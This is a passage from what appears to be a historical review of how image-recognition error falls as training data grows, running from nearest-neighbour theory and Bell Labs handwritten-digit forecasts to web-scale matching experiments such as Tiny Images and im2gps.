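With 20 dimensions (d = 20), ten times as much data cuts the excess error by only about 21%. The excess error would halve with each tenfold increase if d were about 6.6. Even a 32 × 32 colour thumbnail consists of 3,072 numbers, and with d = 3,072 a tenfold increase would remove about 0.15% of the excess error.

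Snapp and colleagues proved the formula for smooth distributions whose density stays above a positive minimum throughout their range. They then simulated two overlapping bell-shaped distributions in one to five dimensions, with up to 200 stored examples. These distributions break the second condition, but the errors still followed the predicted exponents. However, the researchers adjusted b by eye, and the simulations used far fewer dimensions and examples than real image datasets have.

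They were unsure whether neural networks would have the same problem. VC theory suggested that the number of examples a network needs might grow only moderately with d. But nobody could tell in advance whether a given network suited a given task, and searching through all possible networks would bring back something like the nearest-neighbour problem. They pointed out that prior knowledge could speed up learning if it let researchers describe each example with fewer features. On this account, better features raise the exponent and so make additional data more valuable.

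### The dimension of the data

Each frame in a video of a chair on a turntable has thousands of pixels, but a single number, the chair's angle, determines them all. Such images lie on a manifold, a smooth surface of few dimensions inside the larger space of all possible images. If d in the formula is the dimension of this surface, the exponent need not be impractically small.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, used this idea to explain why a network's loss, a graded measure of how wrong its outputs are, falls as the network grows. In their model, a network cuts the d-dimensional manifold into small cells of width s and fits a flat piece in each. The number of cells, and with it the number of weights needed, grows as s^(−d), while the squared error within a cell shrinks as s^4. The loss should therefore fall as the number of weights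 to the power −4/d.

Sharma and Kaplan's formula worked well in artificial tasks where they set the number of relevant inputs, from 2 to 19. It also worked for a simple network on CIFAR-10, but the trends on three other sets of small images were less clear. For a language model, they measured a dimension, d, of at least 90, while the exponent implied about 53. They derived the formula for network size and only suggested that dataset size might behave similarly. They also measured d from the activity inside trained networks, so a forecaster would have had to train a network first.

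*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to dataset size and distinguished two regimes. In the variance-limited regime, the network is small compared with its training set. More data mainly averages out the effects of chance in which examples were sampled, and the loss approaches the minimum for that network as 1/n, whatever the images are. In the resolution-limited regime, the network is large enough to fit every training example. More data narrows the gaps between examples on the manifold, as in the nearest-neighbour argument, and the exponent is proportional to 1/d.

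This distinction helps reconcile the older theories with the smaller measured exponents. The error of a classifier of fixed size can quickly approach a high floor. When researchers enlarge their networks as datasets grow, error falls more slowly, but toward a lower floor. Hestness and colleagues had seen something similar in machine translation. For networks of fixed size, the error above the floor fell with exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, but the error of the best network at each dataset size fell with an exponent of only 0.128. Even the exponents for the fixed networks were below the 1/2 that the researchers had expected from theory.

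Bahri and colleagues found that merging image categories into broader ones did not change the exponent, but changing the images or adding noise to them affected it strongly. An exponent measured on images of digits might therefore be wrong for photographs. For standard image datasets, the link between the exponent and the measured dimension was "less clear" than in artificial tasks.

Another possible explanation, besides dimension, is that some things are much rarer than others. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives a power law from this, using a toy model that memorises the items it has seen and errs only on those it has not. If the frequency of the k-th most common item is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), the error falls as a power of the sample size, with an exponent of α/(1+α). An α of 1 gives 0.50, and an α of 0.43 gives 0.30. More data reduces the error by supplying rare items, and the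 argument does not require a smooth surface. The paper calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning and leaves open whether the formula holds outside it.

D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025) also applied the statistical-mechanics approach to modern image networks, in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*. They studied how a perceptron's error changes as its weights grow during training, then looked for the same pattern in three kinds of deep network on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Early in training, error fell as a power of a measure of the weights' overall size, and the curve was the same for every number of training images, n. The weight size at which error was lowest grew as a power of n. Combining the two relations gives the familiar power law, in which error falls toward a floor as n grows. The theory explains the shape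 of this curve but doesn't predict how fast error falls, because D'Amico and colleagues had to measure both exponents for each network and dataset.

### How much of this a forecaster could have used

All these theories supported the expectation that more data would help, but error can rise for a while even as its upper bound falls. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) looked for such rises in the learning curves of 32 methods on up to 265 datasets. On a carefully chosen subset of 72 datasets, 9.9% of the curves got significantly worse at some point as n increased, and 14.9% had either such a rise or another irregularity, such as a sudden improvement. The typical squared error of a power-law fit was more than ten times as large for curves that got worse as for those that did not.

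A few methods produced most of the badly behaved curves. In the full database, the share was 1.5% for decision trees and 58% for one type of support vector machine, a classifier that separates categories with a boundary. The datasets were tables of measurements, mostly much smaller than modern image collections, and Yan and colleagues used default settings. Their results therefore do not show how often image classifiers get worse with more data.

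The usual exponents of 1/2 to 1 were too high for natural images. With a thousandfold increase in data, an exponent of 1/2 cuts the error above the floor to 3% of its starting value, while the 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured for top-1 error on ImageNet cuts it only to 12%. For top-5 error, the measured exponent was close to 1/2. The nearest-neighbour formula gives 0.309 if d is about 6.5, but a forecaster in 1990 would have had little reason to choose that value over 20 or 100.

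## Measured learning curves for handwritten characters, 1959 to 1998

Theory did not determine the exponent, so forecasters had to measure it. Handwritten characters were the first images for which this was practical. They are small and fall into few categories, and the market for reading cheques and postal codes gave organisations a reason to collect tens of thousands of them.

### Highleyman's 1,800 characters

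In 1959 Bill Highleyman, who was working on a doctoral thesis at Bell Labs, had about 1,800 hand-printed characters, consisting of the 26 letters and ten digits written by 50 people. The computer scientist Ben Recht called them "the first machine learning benchmark dataset" in a thread that gwern reposted. According to Recht, Highleyman's thesis introduced several techniques that are now standard, including separate training and test sets and a form of convolutional network. But Highleyman considered the project a failure, and he and Bell Labs concluded that the computers of 1959 were inadequate for the task.

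Munson, Duda and Hart went back to the same characters in 1968. General statistical methods misread 42 to 60% of them, and the best method the researchers tried misread 32%. Random guessing would have misread about 97%. Since the characters were the same, the drop to 32% came from a better method. It was still unclear how much of the remaining error came from too few examples and how much from illegible characters or poorly chosen features.

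A learning curve might have helped to separate these causes, but 1,800 examples were too few for a useful one. The collection had only 50 examples of each character. If a researcher had set aside a fifth of the collection for testing, or 360 examples, chance would typically have moved a measured error rate of 40% by about 2.6 points in either direction. The training sets could then have ranged from perhaps five to 40 examples per character, less than a tenfold increase.

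### An early curve, and a claim about data

By 1989, collections of handwritten characters were large enough to measure learning curves. Martin and Pittman, in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, trained neural networks on 100 to 35,200 digits from bank cheques and on 500 to about 6,300 hand-printed capital letters, and plotted accuracy against the size of the training set. The best networks misread 4% of new digits and 5% of new letters.

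They also varied the networks. Their simplest digit networks ranged from 18,560 to 142,103 adjustable parameters, but accuracy at a given training size hardly changed. From these measurements, they concluded that people building practical systems should probably spend limited resources on a large, representative training set instead of on trying many network designs. This was a stronger claim for data than most vision researchers made twenty years later.

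The same curves gave Martin and Pittman a reason to doubt worst-case learning theory. One published estimate implied that their largest networks would need roughly a million examples to get below 10% error, but about 5,000 were enough. They suggested that natural recognition tasks are much easier than the worst cases the theory has to cover.

Martin and Pittman's claim about network design has not held up as well, probably because of the quality of their images. A program had split the cheque amounts into single digits, often badly. A person who labelled the same test digits got 3.4% wrong, and the best networks were already at 4%, so a better design had little room to show an advantage. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) later compared designs on cleaner digits, using the same 60,000 training examples for each. A standard network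 with one hidden layer had an error rate of 4.7%, and more than tripling the size of that layer lowered it only to 4.5%. A convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns at every position in the image, reached 0.95%. Martin and Pittman were right that size alone made little difference, but they had also tested networks with this kind of structure and found only a slight benefit.

### How Bell Labs got to 60,000 digits

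The cleaner digits came from a group at Bell Labs that had outgrown several earlier collections, as *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) describes. The first had 1,200 digits written by 12 cooperative friends of the researchers, and programs soon read more than 99% of the test digits correctly. The second had 7,064 training digits and 2,007 test digits from handwritten US postal codes. About 2% of these test digits were so badly cut that they limited the accuracy a program could reach, however much training data it had. As its programs improved, the group realised it was "starved for training data". The test set was also too small, because an error rate of 3% meant only 60 mistakes, and chance typically changes that count by about eight.

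The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then released a much larger collection, but census workers had written the training digits and high-school students had written the test digits. Programs that misread fewer than 1% of held-out census digits did much worse on the students' writing. The Bell Labs group mixed the two sources and split the mixture into new training and test sets to create MNIST, which has 60,000 training digits. The mixing mattered for learning curves because the theory behind them assumes that training and test examples come from the same source.

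### Forecasting an error before training

In 1993, Cortes and colleagues, in the same group, had many candidate network designs, and training just one on the full 60,000 digits took weeks. Training every candidate on a small sample and keeping the best was faster but can pick the wrong one, because learning curves cross. In their illustration, the classifier with the lowest error at 10,000 digits was no longer the best choice above 15,000.

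Their solution was to forecast each classifier's error at full size from cheaper runs. They modelled two errors together. Test error falls toward a floor as the training set grows. Training error, the share of its own training examples that the classifier gets wrong, usually rises, because a small set is easier to fit than a large one. In the simplest version, the two errors approach the same floor from opposite sides at the same rate:

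test error = a + b × n^(−β)

training error = a − b × n^(−β)

Adding the two equations cancels the terms that depend on n and leaves 2a. Subtracting them cancels the floor and leaves 2b × n^(−β). The logarithm of this difference is log(2b) − β × log(n), so on a plot with two logarithmic axes the difference is a straight line with slope −β. The sum is a horizontal line. The method has four steps, shown here with invented figures:

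1. Measure both errors at moderate training sizes. Suppose the test and training errors are 12% and 4% at 1,000 digits, and 10% and 6% at 4,000.
2. Plot the sum and the difference on logarithmic axes. The sum is 16% at both sizes, and the difference falls from 8% to 4%.
3. Fit a straight line to each and read off the parameters. Half the sum gives a floor of 8%. The difference halves when n quadruples, so β is 0.5.
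4. Extend the lines to the full dataset. At 64,000 digits, 16 times the largest measured size, the difference is 1%, and the predicted test error is 8.5%.

This forecast depends on the training errors, because the sum of the training and test errors determines the floor. With only the two test errors, 12% and 10%, someone could also have fitted a power law with no floor, which would have predicted 6.9% at 64,000 digits.

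Cortes and colleagues called the assumption of equal b convenient but not crucial. If b differs between the training and test errors, their difference is still a straight line, and a suitably weighted sum is still horizontal. The method needs a classifier that cannot fit all of its training examples. A classifier that fits them all has zero training error at every training-set size, so the sum is just the test error and gives no separate estimate of the floor.

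They first tried the method on simple classifiers that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 using 256 input numbers. They fitted the lines to training sets of up to 2,560 digits and extended them to 15,360, six times as many. The measured errors matched the forecast closely. A small network with one hidden layer also gave straight lines, but they showed only that the formula fitted and made no forecast for that network.

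The more demanding test compared LeNet, the group's convolutional network, with a new version that had additional pattern detectors. Training on 12,000 digits made it clear that the new network would beat the old one on the full dataset, but not by how much, and the full run would take three weeks. Cortes and colleagues measured the new network's error at three smaller training-set sizes and extended the trend to 60,000 digits. They predicted an error less than half that of the old network and considered this a strong reason to go ahead. The error measured after the full run agreed well with the forecast.

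This was a prediction of the error level, made before an expensive decision and then checked. It covered one network and extrapolated only about fivefold from 12,000 digits. A moderately wrong exponent changes the prediction little over so short a range, so the success on digits could not show that the same method would work from 10,000 photographs to 10 million.

Cortes and colleagues based their link between harder tasks and smaller exponents on three tasks. They measured difficulty by the floor, the error that more data could not remove. They could make a task harder for a classifier by limiting the size of its weights, which raised the floor. The exponents they plotted ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9. A tenfold increase in data removes 87% of the error above the floor with an exponent of 0.9, and 75% with an exponent of 0.6. Error on harder tasks therefore fell more slowly, toward a higher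 floor.

### Ten digits to 100,000

The Bell Labs forecasts were precise but covered a short range. *Handwritten character classification using nearest neighbor in large databases* (Smith, Bourgoin and colleagues, 1994) covered a much longer range with a much simpler program, a nearest-neighbour classifier. The team, at the computer company Thinking Machines, tested it on digits from NIST using three measures of similarity, two based on pixels and one on features of the pen strokes. Error fell by more than half with every tenfold increase in stored examples, from 10 to 100,000.

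The exponent was therefore above 0.30 if the floor was zero, and higher still if the floor was above zero. By the nearest-neighbour formula, 2/d, this implies fewer than about 6.6 dimensions, even though each digit consists of hundreds of pixels. Such a low number is expected if handwritten digits vary in only a few important ways, such as slant and stroke width.

Pérez-Cortes, Llobet and Arlandis (2000), in *Fast and Accurate Handwritten Character Recognition Using Approximate Nearest Neighbours Search*, reported confirming the result with training sets of 20,089 to 200,193 digits. The confirmation is limited because they apparently used the same NIST digits, and only the last doubling of their range went beyond the sizes that Smith and colleagues had covered. Still, they used different preprocessing and a faster, approximate search, so the rate did not depend on the details of one program.

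Their results also show how much a predicted error rate depends on the source of the images. After training on the training set of census workers' digits, the program misread 0.79% of other digits by census workers. After training on the full census collection, it misread 4.84% of the digits by high-school students, about six times the rate. Even an accurate extrapolation of the census curve would have greatly underestimated the error rate on the students' digits.

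### LeNet-5 and artificial digits

The best-known plot of error against training size from this period is probably the one for LeNet-5, a larger successor to LeNet. In their 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues trained it on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 MNIST digits and concluded from the trend that more data would improve it further. They did not fit a formula to the results, which covered only a fourfold range of training sizes.

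LeCun and colleagues also looked at the 82 test digits that one version of LeNet-5 misclassified. Some were ambiguous even to people. Others were easy for people to read but written in a style rare in the training set, and the researchers took these as a sign that more training examples would help.

LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 shifted, stretched, squeezed and slanted copies to their 60,000 training images, and LeNet-5's error fell from 0.95% to 0.8%. This is a small gain for ten times as many images, and the figures were uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points. If LeNet-5 had improved at the minimum rate that Smith and colleagues found for nearest-neighbour classifiers, ten times as many real digits would have brought the error below 0.5%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers did not lengthen the training, so the network processed each image only about twice.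 But a slanted copy of a familiar 7 also adds less information than a 7 by a new writer. Pérez-Cortes and colleagues gained more by adding four slanted copies of every digit, which reduced their error from 0.79% to 0.57%, but five times as many real digits should have brought it below 0.49% at the rate they had confirmed.

After training on all 60,000 digits, LeNet-5 had an error of 0.95% on test digits and 0.35% on training digits. The simple version of the 1993 method estimates the error floor as half the sum of these errors, or about 0.65%. That estimate may have been correct for LeNet-5 as its designers trained it, but a forecast for other networks could not treat it as a limit. According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the history of benchmarks, a wide range of convolutional designs now easily get below 0.5% on MNIST.

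With the same 60,000 digits, a plain nearest-neighbour program had an error rate of 5.0%. If each tenfold increase in data halved its error, it would have needed about 250 times as many digits, or 15 million, to match LeNet-5. It would have needed fewer at the faster rates that Smith and colleagues reported, but changing the method clearly reduced error as much as adding a great deal of data would have.

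### Were these the first scaling laws?

A scaling law in the strict sense requires a fitted formula, a wide range of training set sizes and a test by extrapolation. Each of these appeared in at least one of the character studies, but no single study had all three.

| Study | Training sizes | Result | Check beyond the measured sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Pittman, 1989 | 100 to 35,200 digits | Plotted curves | None |
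| Cortes and colleagues, 1993, simple classifiers | Up to 2,560 digits | Power law with a floor | Yes, to 15,360 |
| Cortes and colleagues, 1993, LeNet | Three sizes below 60,000 | Power law with a floor | Yes, at 60,000 |
| Smith and colleagues, 1994 | 10 to 100,000 digits | Error more than halves per tenfold increase | Later, to about 200,000 |
| LeCun and colleagues, 1998 | 15,000 to 60,000 digits | Plotted curve | None |

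Cortes and colleagues have the best claim to be first if the important step is extrapolating from a fitted formula. Smith and colleagues have the better claim if it is showing a regular rate of improvement over several orders of magnitude, though they reported only a minimum rate, not a fitted exponent. Martin and Pittman were earlier than both but drew their curves without proposing a formula. None of the three studied natural images, and the longest curve ended at less than a tenth the size of the ImageNet contest's training set.

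A larger difference from later work is the treatment of model size. Modern scaling laws often give the error as a function of both data and model size, so that researchers can work out how large a network to train on a given dataset. LeCun and colleagues came close to this in 1998. They wrote that the gap between test error and training error shrinks roughly as

gap = k × (h / n)^β

where k is a constant, h is the effective capacity of the network, meaning how flexible it is, and β lies between 0.5 and 1. Doubling the capacity and the data together leaves the gap unchanged. A more flexible network also has a lower training error, so for any amount of data there is a best capacity, at which the total of training error and gap is lowest. This is the trade-off that joint scaling laws later put into numbers. But the formula does not give the rate at which training error falls with capacity, and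 capacity is not the same thing as the number of weights, so it could not tell anyone how large the next network should be.

LeCun and colleagues used learning curves to guide their network designs. In 1995 they reported that they had measured training and test error at different training set sizes and concluded from the curves that their networks needed more capacity. LeNet-1 had about 3,000 adjustable parameters and an error of 1.7%, LeNet-4 had 17,000 and an error of 1.1%, and LeNet-5 had 60,000. The group added that larger networks need larger training sets, and predicted that the advantages of neural networks over methods that store examples would increase as databases grew. They gave no rate for either trend. The three networks differed in design as well as size, so their errors don't show the effect of size alone.

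### Why the forecasts stayed with digits

Object recognition researchers adopted learning curves, as in the 2006 comparison by Ponce and colleagues. They did not adopt the practice of fitting a formula to the curve and extending it to training set sizes that nobody had tried, probably for practical reasons.

Cortes and colleagues already had 60,000 labelled digits and wanted to avoid wasting weeks of computer time on poor classifiers. Caltech 101 had only a few thousand training images, so a researcher could train every candidate classifier on all of them. A forecast would have been useful there mainly for deciding whether to collect more photographs, and nobody could have checked it until someone had collected them. Cortes's group at Bell Labs could check its forecast in three weeks.

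Researchers compared methods in a way that gave them little reason to vary training set size. According to *Datasets*, MNIST's creators intended it from the beginning as a benchmark for comparing methods. For several years LeCun kept a public list of the error rates that different methods reached with the standard training set. A researcher could move up the list with a better method, but not by measuring how an existing one improved between 15,000 and 60,000 digits. Researchers in object recognition adopted the same kind of contest, with a fixed training set and one main score.

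Learning curves were also harder to measure on photographs. Training sets had at most 50 images per category, so their sizes varied by little more than a factor of ten, and a classifier that fits so few images perfectly has no training error from which to estimate the error that would remain with unlimited data. Using the exponent from digits would have been a mistake, because even 0.6, the low end of the range that Cortes and colleagues plotted, is about twice the 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues later measured for top-1 error on ImageNet.

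## Object recognition by matching against millions of web images

Smith and colleagues had shown that a nearest-neighbour program reads digits better as it stores more examples. Photographs were a harder test of this idea, because they vary more than digits and researchers had fewer of them. *80 Million Tiny Images* (Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, 2008) describes the largest experiment of this kind. It notes that object-recognition studies typically used between 100 and 10,000 images. By then, search engines and photo-sharing sites had made it practical to collect millions.

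Researchers collect a huge number of images that come with some information, such as a search term or a location. Given a new image, a program finds the closest matches in the collection and transfers their information to it, usually by a vote. The method needs no model of what a dog or a car looks like, but it works only if the collection contains something similar enough to the new image.

### Seventy-nine million thumbnails

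Torralba and colleagues asked how large a collection such simple matching would need to recognise objects reliably, and they were not sure that any practical size would be enough. Even at 32 × 32 pixels, about 10^7400 different colour images are possible, while a person sees only about 10^11 frames in a hundred years. But almost all of the possible images look like random noise, and real scenes might occupy a small enough part of the full range for a web-sized collection to cover.

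To build the collection, Torralba and colleagues spent eight months searching seven image search engines for every non-abstract noun in WordNet. After removing blank images and duplicates within each noun, they had 79,302,017 images under 75,062 nouns, an average of 1,056 per noun. Each image's only label was the noun used to find it. They withdrew the collection in 2020 (The Next Web, 2020), after *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) identified offensive terms among its labels.

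They shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels so that they could store and compare millions of them. To check that the thumbnails contained enough information, they asked people to sort pictures into 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and forests. Accuracy on colour thumbnails was only 7% lower than on images with 64 times as many pixels. In another test, four people looked for cars in thumbnails and did better than the best programs of the day with the full-size photographs. The thumbnails contained enough information for people to recognise scenes and objects, but a simple program could not necessarily use it.

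### Finding neighbours and counting votes

The simplest comparison in the paper evens out overall brightness and contrast, subtracts one image from the other pixel by pixel, and adds up the squared differences. A small total means a close match. This measure treats two pictures of the same car as different if the car is slightly further to the left in one of them, so Torralba and colleagues also tried a more tolerant measure that can mirror, shift and rescale the stored image and then move each pixel a little to improve the fit.

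Comparing a new image with all 79 million in full would have been slow, so the program first compared 19-number summaries of the images, kept the 16,000 closest candidates, and ran the full comparison only on those. Each of the 80 best matches then counted as a vote for its own noun and for every broader category above that noun in WordNet, so an image found under "yellowfin tuna" was also a vote for "fish" and "animal".

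For one test picture of a chemist, 44 of the 80 matches voted for "organism" and 33 for "person", but the top occupational category, "worker", got only six votes. The program could recognize a person but not what kind of person. Voting also reduces the harm from wrong labels, because they tend to scatter over unrelated nouns while correct labels agree at some level of the hierarchy.

### What ten thousand times as many images bought

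Torralba and colleagues repeated their tests on collections that grew tenfold at each step, from 7,900 images to all 79 million. They first measured how often an image had a close match, using a correlation that equals 1 for identical pictures. Close matches became more common as the collection grew, and with all 79 million images, about a third had a match with a correlation above 0.8. Three people who judged pairs of images were much more likely to put both in the same category when the correlation was above that level. This made matching look promising, although about two-thirds of the images had no match that close.

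To test recognition, they drew 1,125 random images from the collection and measured how well the votes separated images containing a given object from the rest. Their score, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the program ranks a random image with the object above a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. With the full collection, the score was 0.87 for people, 0.85 for cars, 0.75 for animals and 0.70 for birds. Average scores rose with dataset size for both broad and narrow categories, and they compared this with Banko and Brill's findings for language.

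These scores are rough. The hand-labelled test images included only seven insects, so the 0.82 for insects could easily have been quite different. The test images also came from the same searches as the stored ones, and the collection contained copies of some images under different nouns. A larger collection is more likely to contain a copy of a test image, which would make the benefit of data look bigger than it was. Torralba and colleagues removed such copies by hand when they measured how often images had close matches.

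Their best-known remark on the rate of improvement, made in a caption, is that "we need to increase the size of the dataset logarithmically" to have an effect. They evidently meant that the collection must grow by large factors, not very slowly as the wording literally implies, because the examples beside it use 7,900, 790,000 and 79 million images. This is what the nearest-neighbour formula predicts, since in 20 dimensions ten thousand times as many images shorten the typical distance to the closest match by only 37%.

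They also forecast the recognition score at about 2 billion images, their estimate of what Google's image search contained. They plotted score against the logarithm of dataset size, extended the trend in a straight line, and marked the expected score with a red dot. They made this log-linear prediction for natural images nine years before Sun and colleagues published theirs. It was safer than many later extrapolations because it reached only 25 times beyond the largest measured collection, after measurements that covered a ten-thousandfold range. But they chose a straight line without fitting competing formulas.

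### People were the easy case

The most impressive result was for finding people. Torralba and colleagues collected 1,018 images that the search engine Altavista returned for "person", of which 544 contained people, and used the votes to sort them. The matching program did about as well on thumbnails as a dedicated face detector did on the full-size images, and far better than the face detector did on thumbnails.

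The comparison favoured matching in some ways. A face detector needs a fairly large face turned towards the camera, while the test counted people in any pose, including those whose faces were hidden. Altavista was also one of the search engines used to build the collection, so the collection may have contained copies of some test images.

People were also unusually common, appearing in 23% of the images. That is about 18 million pictures, or 17,000 times the average number per noun. A query showing a standing man in a suit could find many other standing men in suits. Few other categories had similar coverage, although broad ones could draw on the images of all the more specific nouns under them.

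Collecting more images of the same kind does not fix this imbalance. In a hand-labelled sample, people made up 29% of the objects and plants 16%, while many other categories were rare. A collection ten times larger would have ten times as many images of a rare object, but that might still be too few. Torralba and colleagues concluded that many categories would always have too few examples and would need "sophisticated object models" or knowledge transferred from other categories. Their claim that large datasets could replace elaborate methods therefore applied mainly to common objects.

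### Filling holes in photographs

*Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs* (Hays and Efros, 2007), from Carnegie Mellon University, used matching to fill holes in pictures. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira later cited this program as their example from images. A user cuts something out of a photograph, such as a parked truck, and the program searches 2.3 million photographs from the website Flickr for similar scenes, comparing colours and the rough position and direction of edges. It then lines up the 200 best matches with the area around the hole, copies in a suitable piece from each, blends the seams, and offers the user the 20 best results.

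Their first experiments, with 10,000 photographs, were "very discouraging". With 1 million, they saw "a qualitative leap in performance". They gave no score for either size, so their evidence on the effect of more data is a verbal comparison of two dataset sizes that differ by a factor of 100.

Twenty people tested how convincing the program's repairs were when it used the full collection. They looked at a mixture of real and repaired photographs, based on 51 test scenes, and judged which were real. They took 37% of the program's repairs for real photographs, compared with 10% for an earlier method that copied material only from the damaged picture. They recognised real photographs as real 87% of the time. The difference between 37% and 10% shows that outside photographs helped, but because it compares two different methods, it doesn't measure how much a larger collection helps the program.

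The leap between 10,000 and 1 million photographs looks like the threshold that Halevy and colleagues proposed, but it may equally have come from steady improvement, because the user needs only one good result out of 20. Suppose each result has a 1% chance of being acceptable with the small collection and a 10% chance with the large one. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one is acceptable rises from 18% to 88%. A tool can therefore go from nearly useless to mostly useful without any sudden change in the quality of its matches.

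Repairing a picture also allows more acceptable results than recognition does, because any plausible piece of street can fill the gap, even if the program cannot identify what the piece shows. Hays and Efros reported that the program sometimes inserted half an object because it could not detect where objects ended.

### Guessing where a photograph was taken

Hays and Efros produced a proper curve in their next project, im2gps (2008), which estimates where on Earth a photograph was taken. *Large Scale Scene Matching for Graphics and Vision* (2009), Hays's doctoral thesis, describes it in detail. They collected about 6 million Flickr photographs with map coordinates and tested the program on 237 others, after removing the test photographers' other pictures from the collection. The simplest version guesses the location of the most similar photograph, and a guess counts as correct if it is within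 200 km of the true location.

This task does not involve naming objects, but the coordinates supply millions of answers without hand labelling. Hays and Efros could therefore vary the size of the collection from about 90 photographs to 6 million. With 90, the program was right about 1% of the time, no better than picking a photograph at random, and with 6 million it was right 16% of the time. Hays described the rise as slow but steady. Accuracy doubled between 600,000 and 6 million photographs.

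Accuracy rose from about 8% to 16% over the last tenfold increase in data, so error fell from 92% to 84%. If the error floor is zero, this implies a power-law exponent of only about 0.04. Forecasts from these two points differ considerably depending on whether accuracy keeps doubling with each tenfold increase or error keeps following the power law.

| Pattern that continues | 6 million | 60 million | 600 million | 6 billion |
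|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy doubles per tenfold increase | 16% | 32% | 64% | above 100% |
| Log-linear, 8 points per tenfold | 16% | 24% | 32% | 40% |
| Power law in error, β = 0.04, no floor | 16% | 23% | 30% | 36% |

The last two rows are nearly the same up to 600 million photographs, so the choice between them would have mattered little for some time. The first row shows why describing a rate as "accuracy doubles" can mislead. The starting figures are also uncertain, because 16% of 237 photographs is 38 correct guesses, and chance typically moves such a result by about 2.4 percentage points.

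The level of accuracy also depended on where the test photographs were taken. Flickr users take many pictures in London and New York and few in Central Asia. When Hays tested the program on 955 photographs spread roughly evenly over the Earth's land, accuracy fell from 16% to 2.3%. The accuracy of random guessing fell by a similar factor, to 0.13%, so matching still helped about as much in relative terms. A forecast based on the original test would have overestimated accuracy on the new one by a factor of seven.

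Hays also found that in 58% of the correct cases, the best match showed the same physical place, such as the Sydney Opera House or a particular Apple store. Adding photographs makes such matches more likely because someone may already have photographed the same spot, but this is of little use for recognising an unfamiliar chair. In the other correct cases, about 7% of all test photographs, the best match showed a different place that looked similar. That is well above the 2.1% that Hays calculated for a program that always identified the type of land cover correctly and then guessed a random location of that type. Matching therefore captured some regional differences finer than land cover, such as those between European and American cities.

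### Could enough data make simple matching sufficient?

Hays and Efros concluded from their repaired photographs that, although nobody could collect every possible image, the number of meaningfully different scenes "might not be astronomically large". If a collection covered them all, a program could solve many vision problems by "brute force", looking up the answer for a similar scene instead of working it out. Torralba and colleagues were more cautious, but thought that 100 million to 1 billion images covered the space of thumbnails reasonably densely, at least for recognising objects.

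Whether this argument works depends on how close a match has to be. A rough match is enough to tell that a picture shows a beach, and pictures of beaches are common. Recognising each person on the beach and what they are doing requires a much closer match, which is harder to find because there are so many possibilities. For example, a scene with ten objects that can each appear in ten distinguishable ways has 10 billion possible arrangements. Hays accepted this point in 2009, writing that brute-force matching "will not solve all of computer vision", and hoped it would supply useful context for other methods.

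He was also disappointed by the Tiny Images curves. He wrote that "the rate of performance growth is not promising", since collections far beyond 80 million images would be hard to build in the near future. But he suspected that the slow growth was partly due to the thumbnails, which contain almost no texture. People recognise small objects in them mainly from context, which programs could not use. If so, the curves showed how much data helps a weak method, and a program with better features might gain more from each tenfold increase in data.

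Labels raise the same difficulty. In an earlier draft of their paper, Torralba and colleagues wrote that less labelling noise would "undoubtedly" have improved all their results by a large amount. They also expected better measures of similarity to effectively enlarge the dataset. The more tolerant measure had already beaten plain pixel differences on the same images. A forecaster could conclude from these experiments that more images would help, and that collections would have to grow by large factors. But the rates were measured for particular matching programs, and the curves did not indicate the rate for a different program.

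The geolocation project allows a rough comparison between adding data and improving the method. In his thesis, Hays added richer features and trained a small classifier on the matches for each query. Together these changes doubled the original method's accuracy, about the same gain as the last tenfold increase in photographs had brought. Parikh and Zitnick, and later Xiangxin Zhu and co-authors, designed recognition experiments that compared data with features and models more directly. Hays eventually gave up the stronger hope, telling students in *Big Data*, a later lecture on these projects, that "we can't really 'brute force' computer vision".

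## Experiments that compared more data with better features and models

The matching experiments varied the size of the image collection far more than they varied the program. Between 2010 and 2015, three research groups tested more directly whether a shortage of training images was limiting recognition.

### People and machines with the same features

In 2010, people easily beat programs at recognizing realistic photographs. In *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition*, Parikh and Zitnick asked whether this was because people learn better from examples, have seen more examples, or use better features.

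In the machine experiments, Parikh and Zitnick tested ten standard classifiers, including nearest-neighbour matching, support vector machines and a small neural network. They used five sets of images: outdoor scenes, indoor scenes, two groups of eight PASCAL object categories, and six categories from Caltech 101. They varied the features and the number of training images, from 2 to 100 per category.

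The researchers wanted to test people on the same information a classifier receives, so they had to prevent participants from recognising the pictures. They turned each image's features into a grid of coloured squares, with the colours representing the features' numerical values. Workers on Mechanical Turk studied labelled grids and then sorted new ones into categories.

Under these conditions, people lost their advantage, doing worse than the best classifiers and about as well as nearest-neighbour matching. Their accuracy levelled off after 4 to 16 training examples, while the machines kept improving. Parikh and Zitnick then used analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in results among its possible causes. They found that the choice of features affected machine accuracy more than the classifier or the number of examples did, except on indoor scenes, where the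 machines did badly with every setting.

The human results are weak evidence about how much data vision needs. In one task, accuracy was 50% with coloured grids but 34% when bars of different heights showed the same numbers, so the scores partly measured how readable the display was. Parikh and Zitnick also included copies of some training grids in a test, and people did no better on them than on new grids. The participants apparently had not memorised the examples, which may be why more examples did not help.

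### What a ceiling of 100 examples can show

Analysis of variance measures only the variation that each factor produces within the experiment, so the ranking depends on how widely the researchers vary each factor. If accuracy rises by 5 points per tenfold increase in data, going from 2 to 100 examples adds 8.5 points, but going from 2 to 1 million would add 28.5, and data might then have ranked first.

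The features, by contrast, varied widely. The crudest sorted an image's pixels into four colours. The best were attributes, such as "furry" or "round", that people had labelled for the PASCAL objects. Parikh and Zitnick warned that someone might call an object furry only after recognising it as a cat, so these features may already have contained part of the answer.

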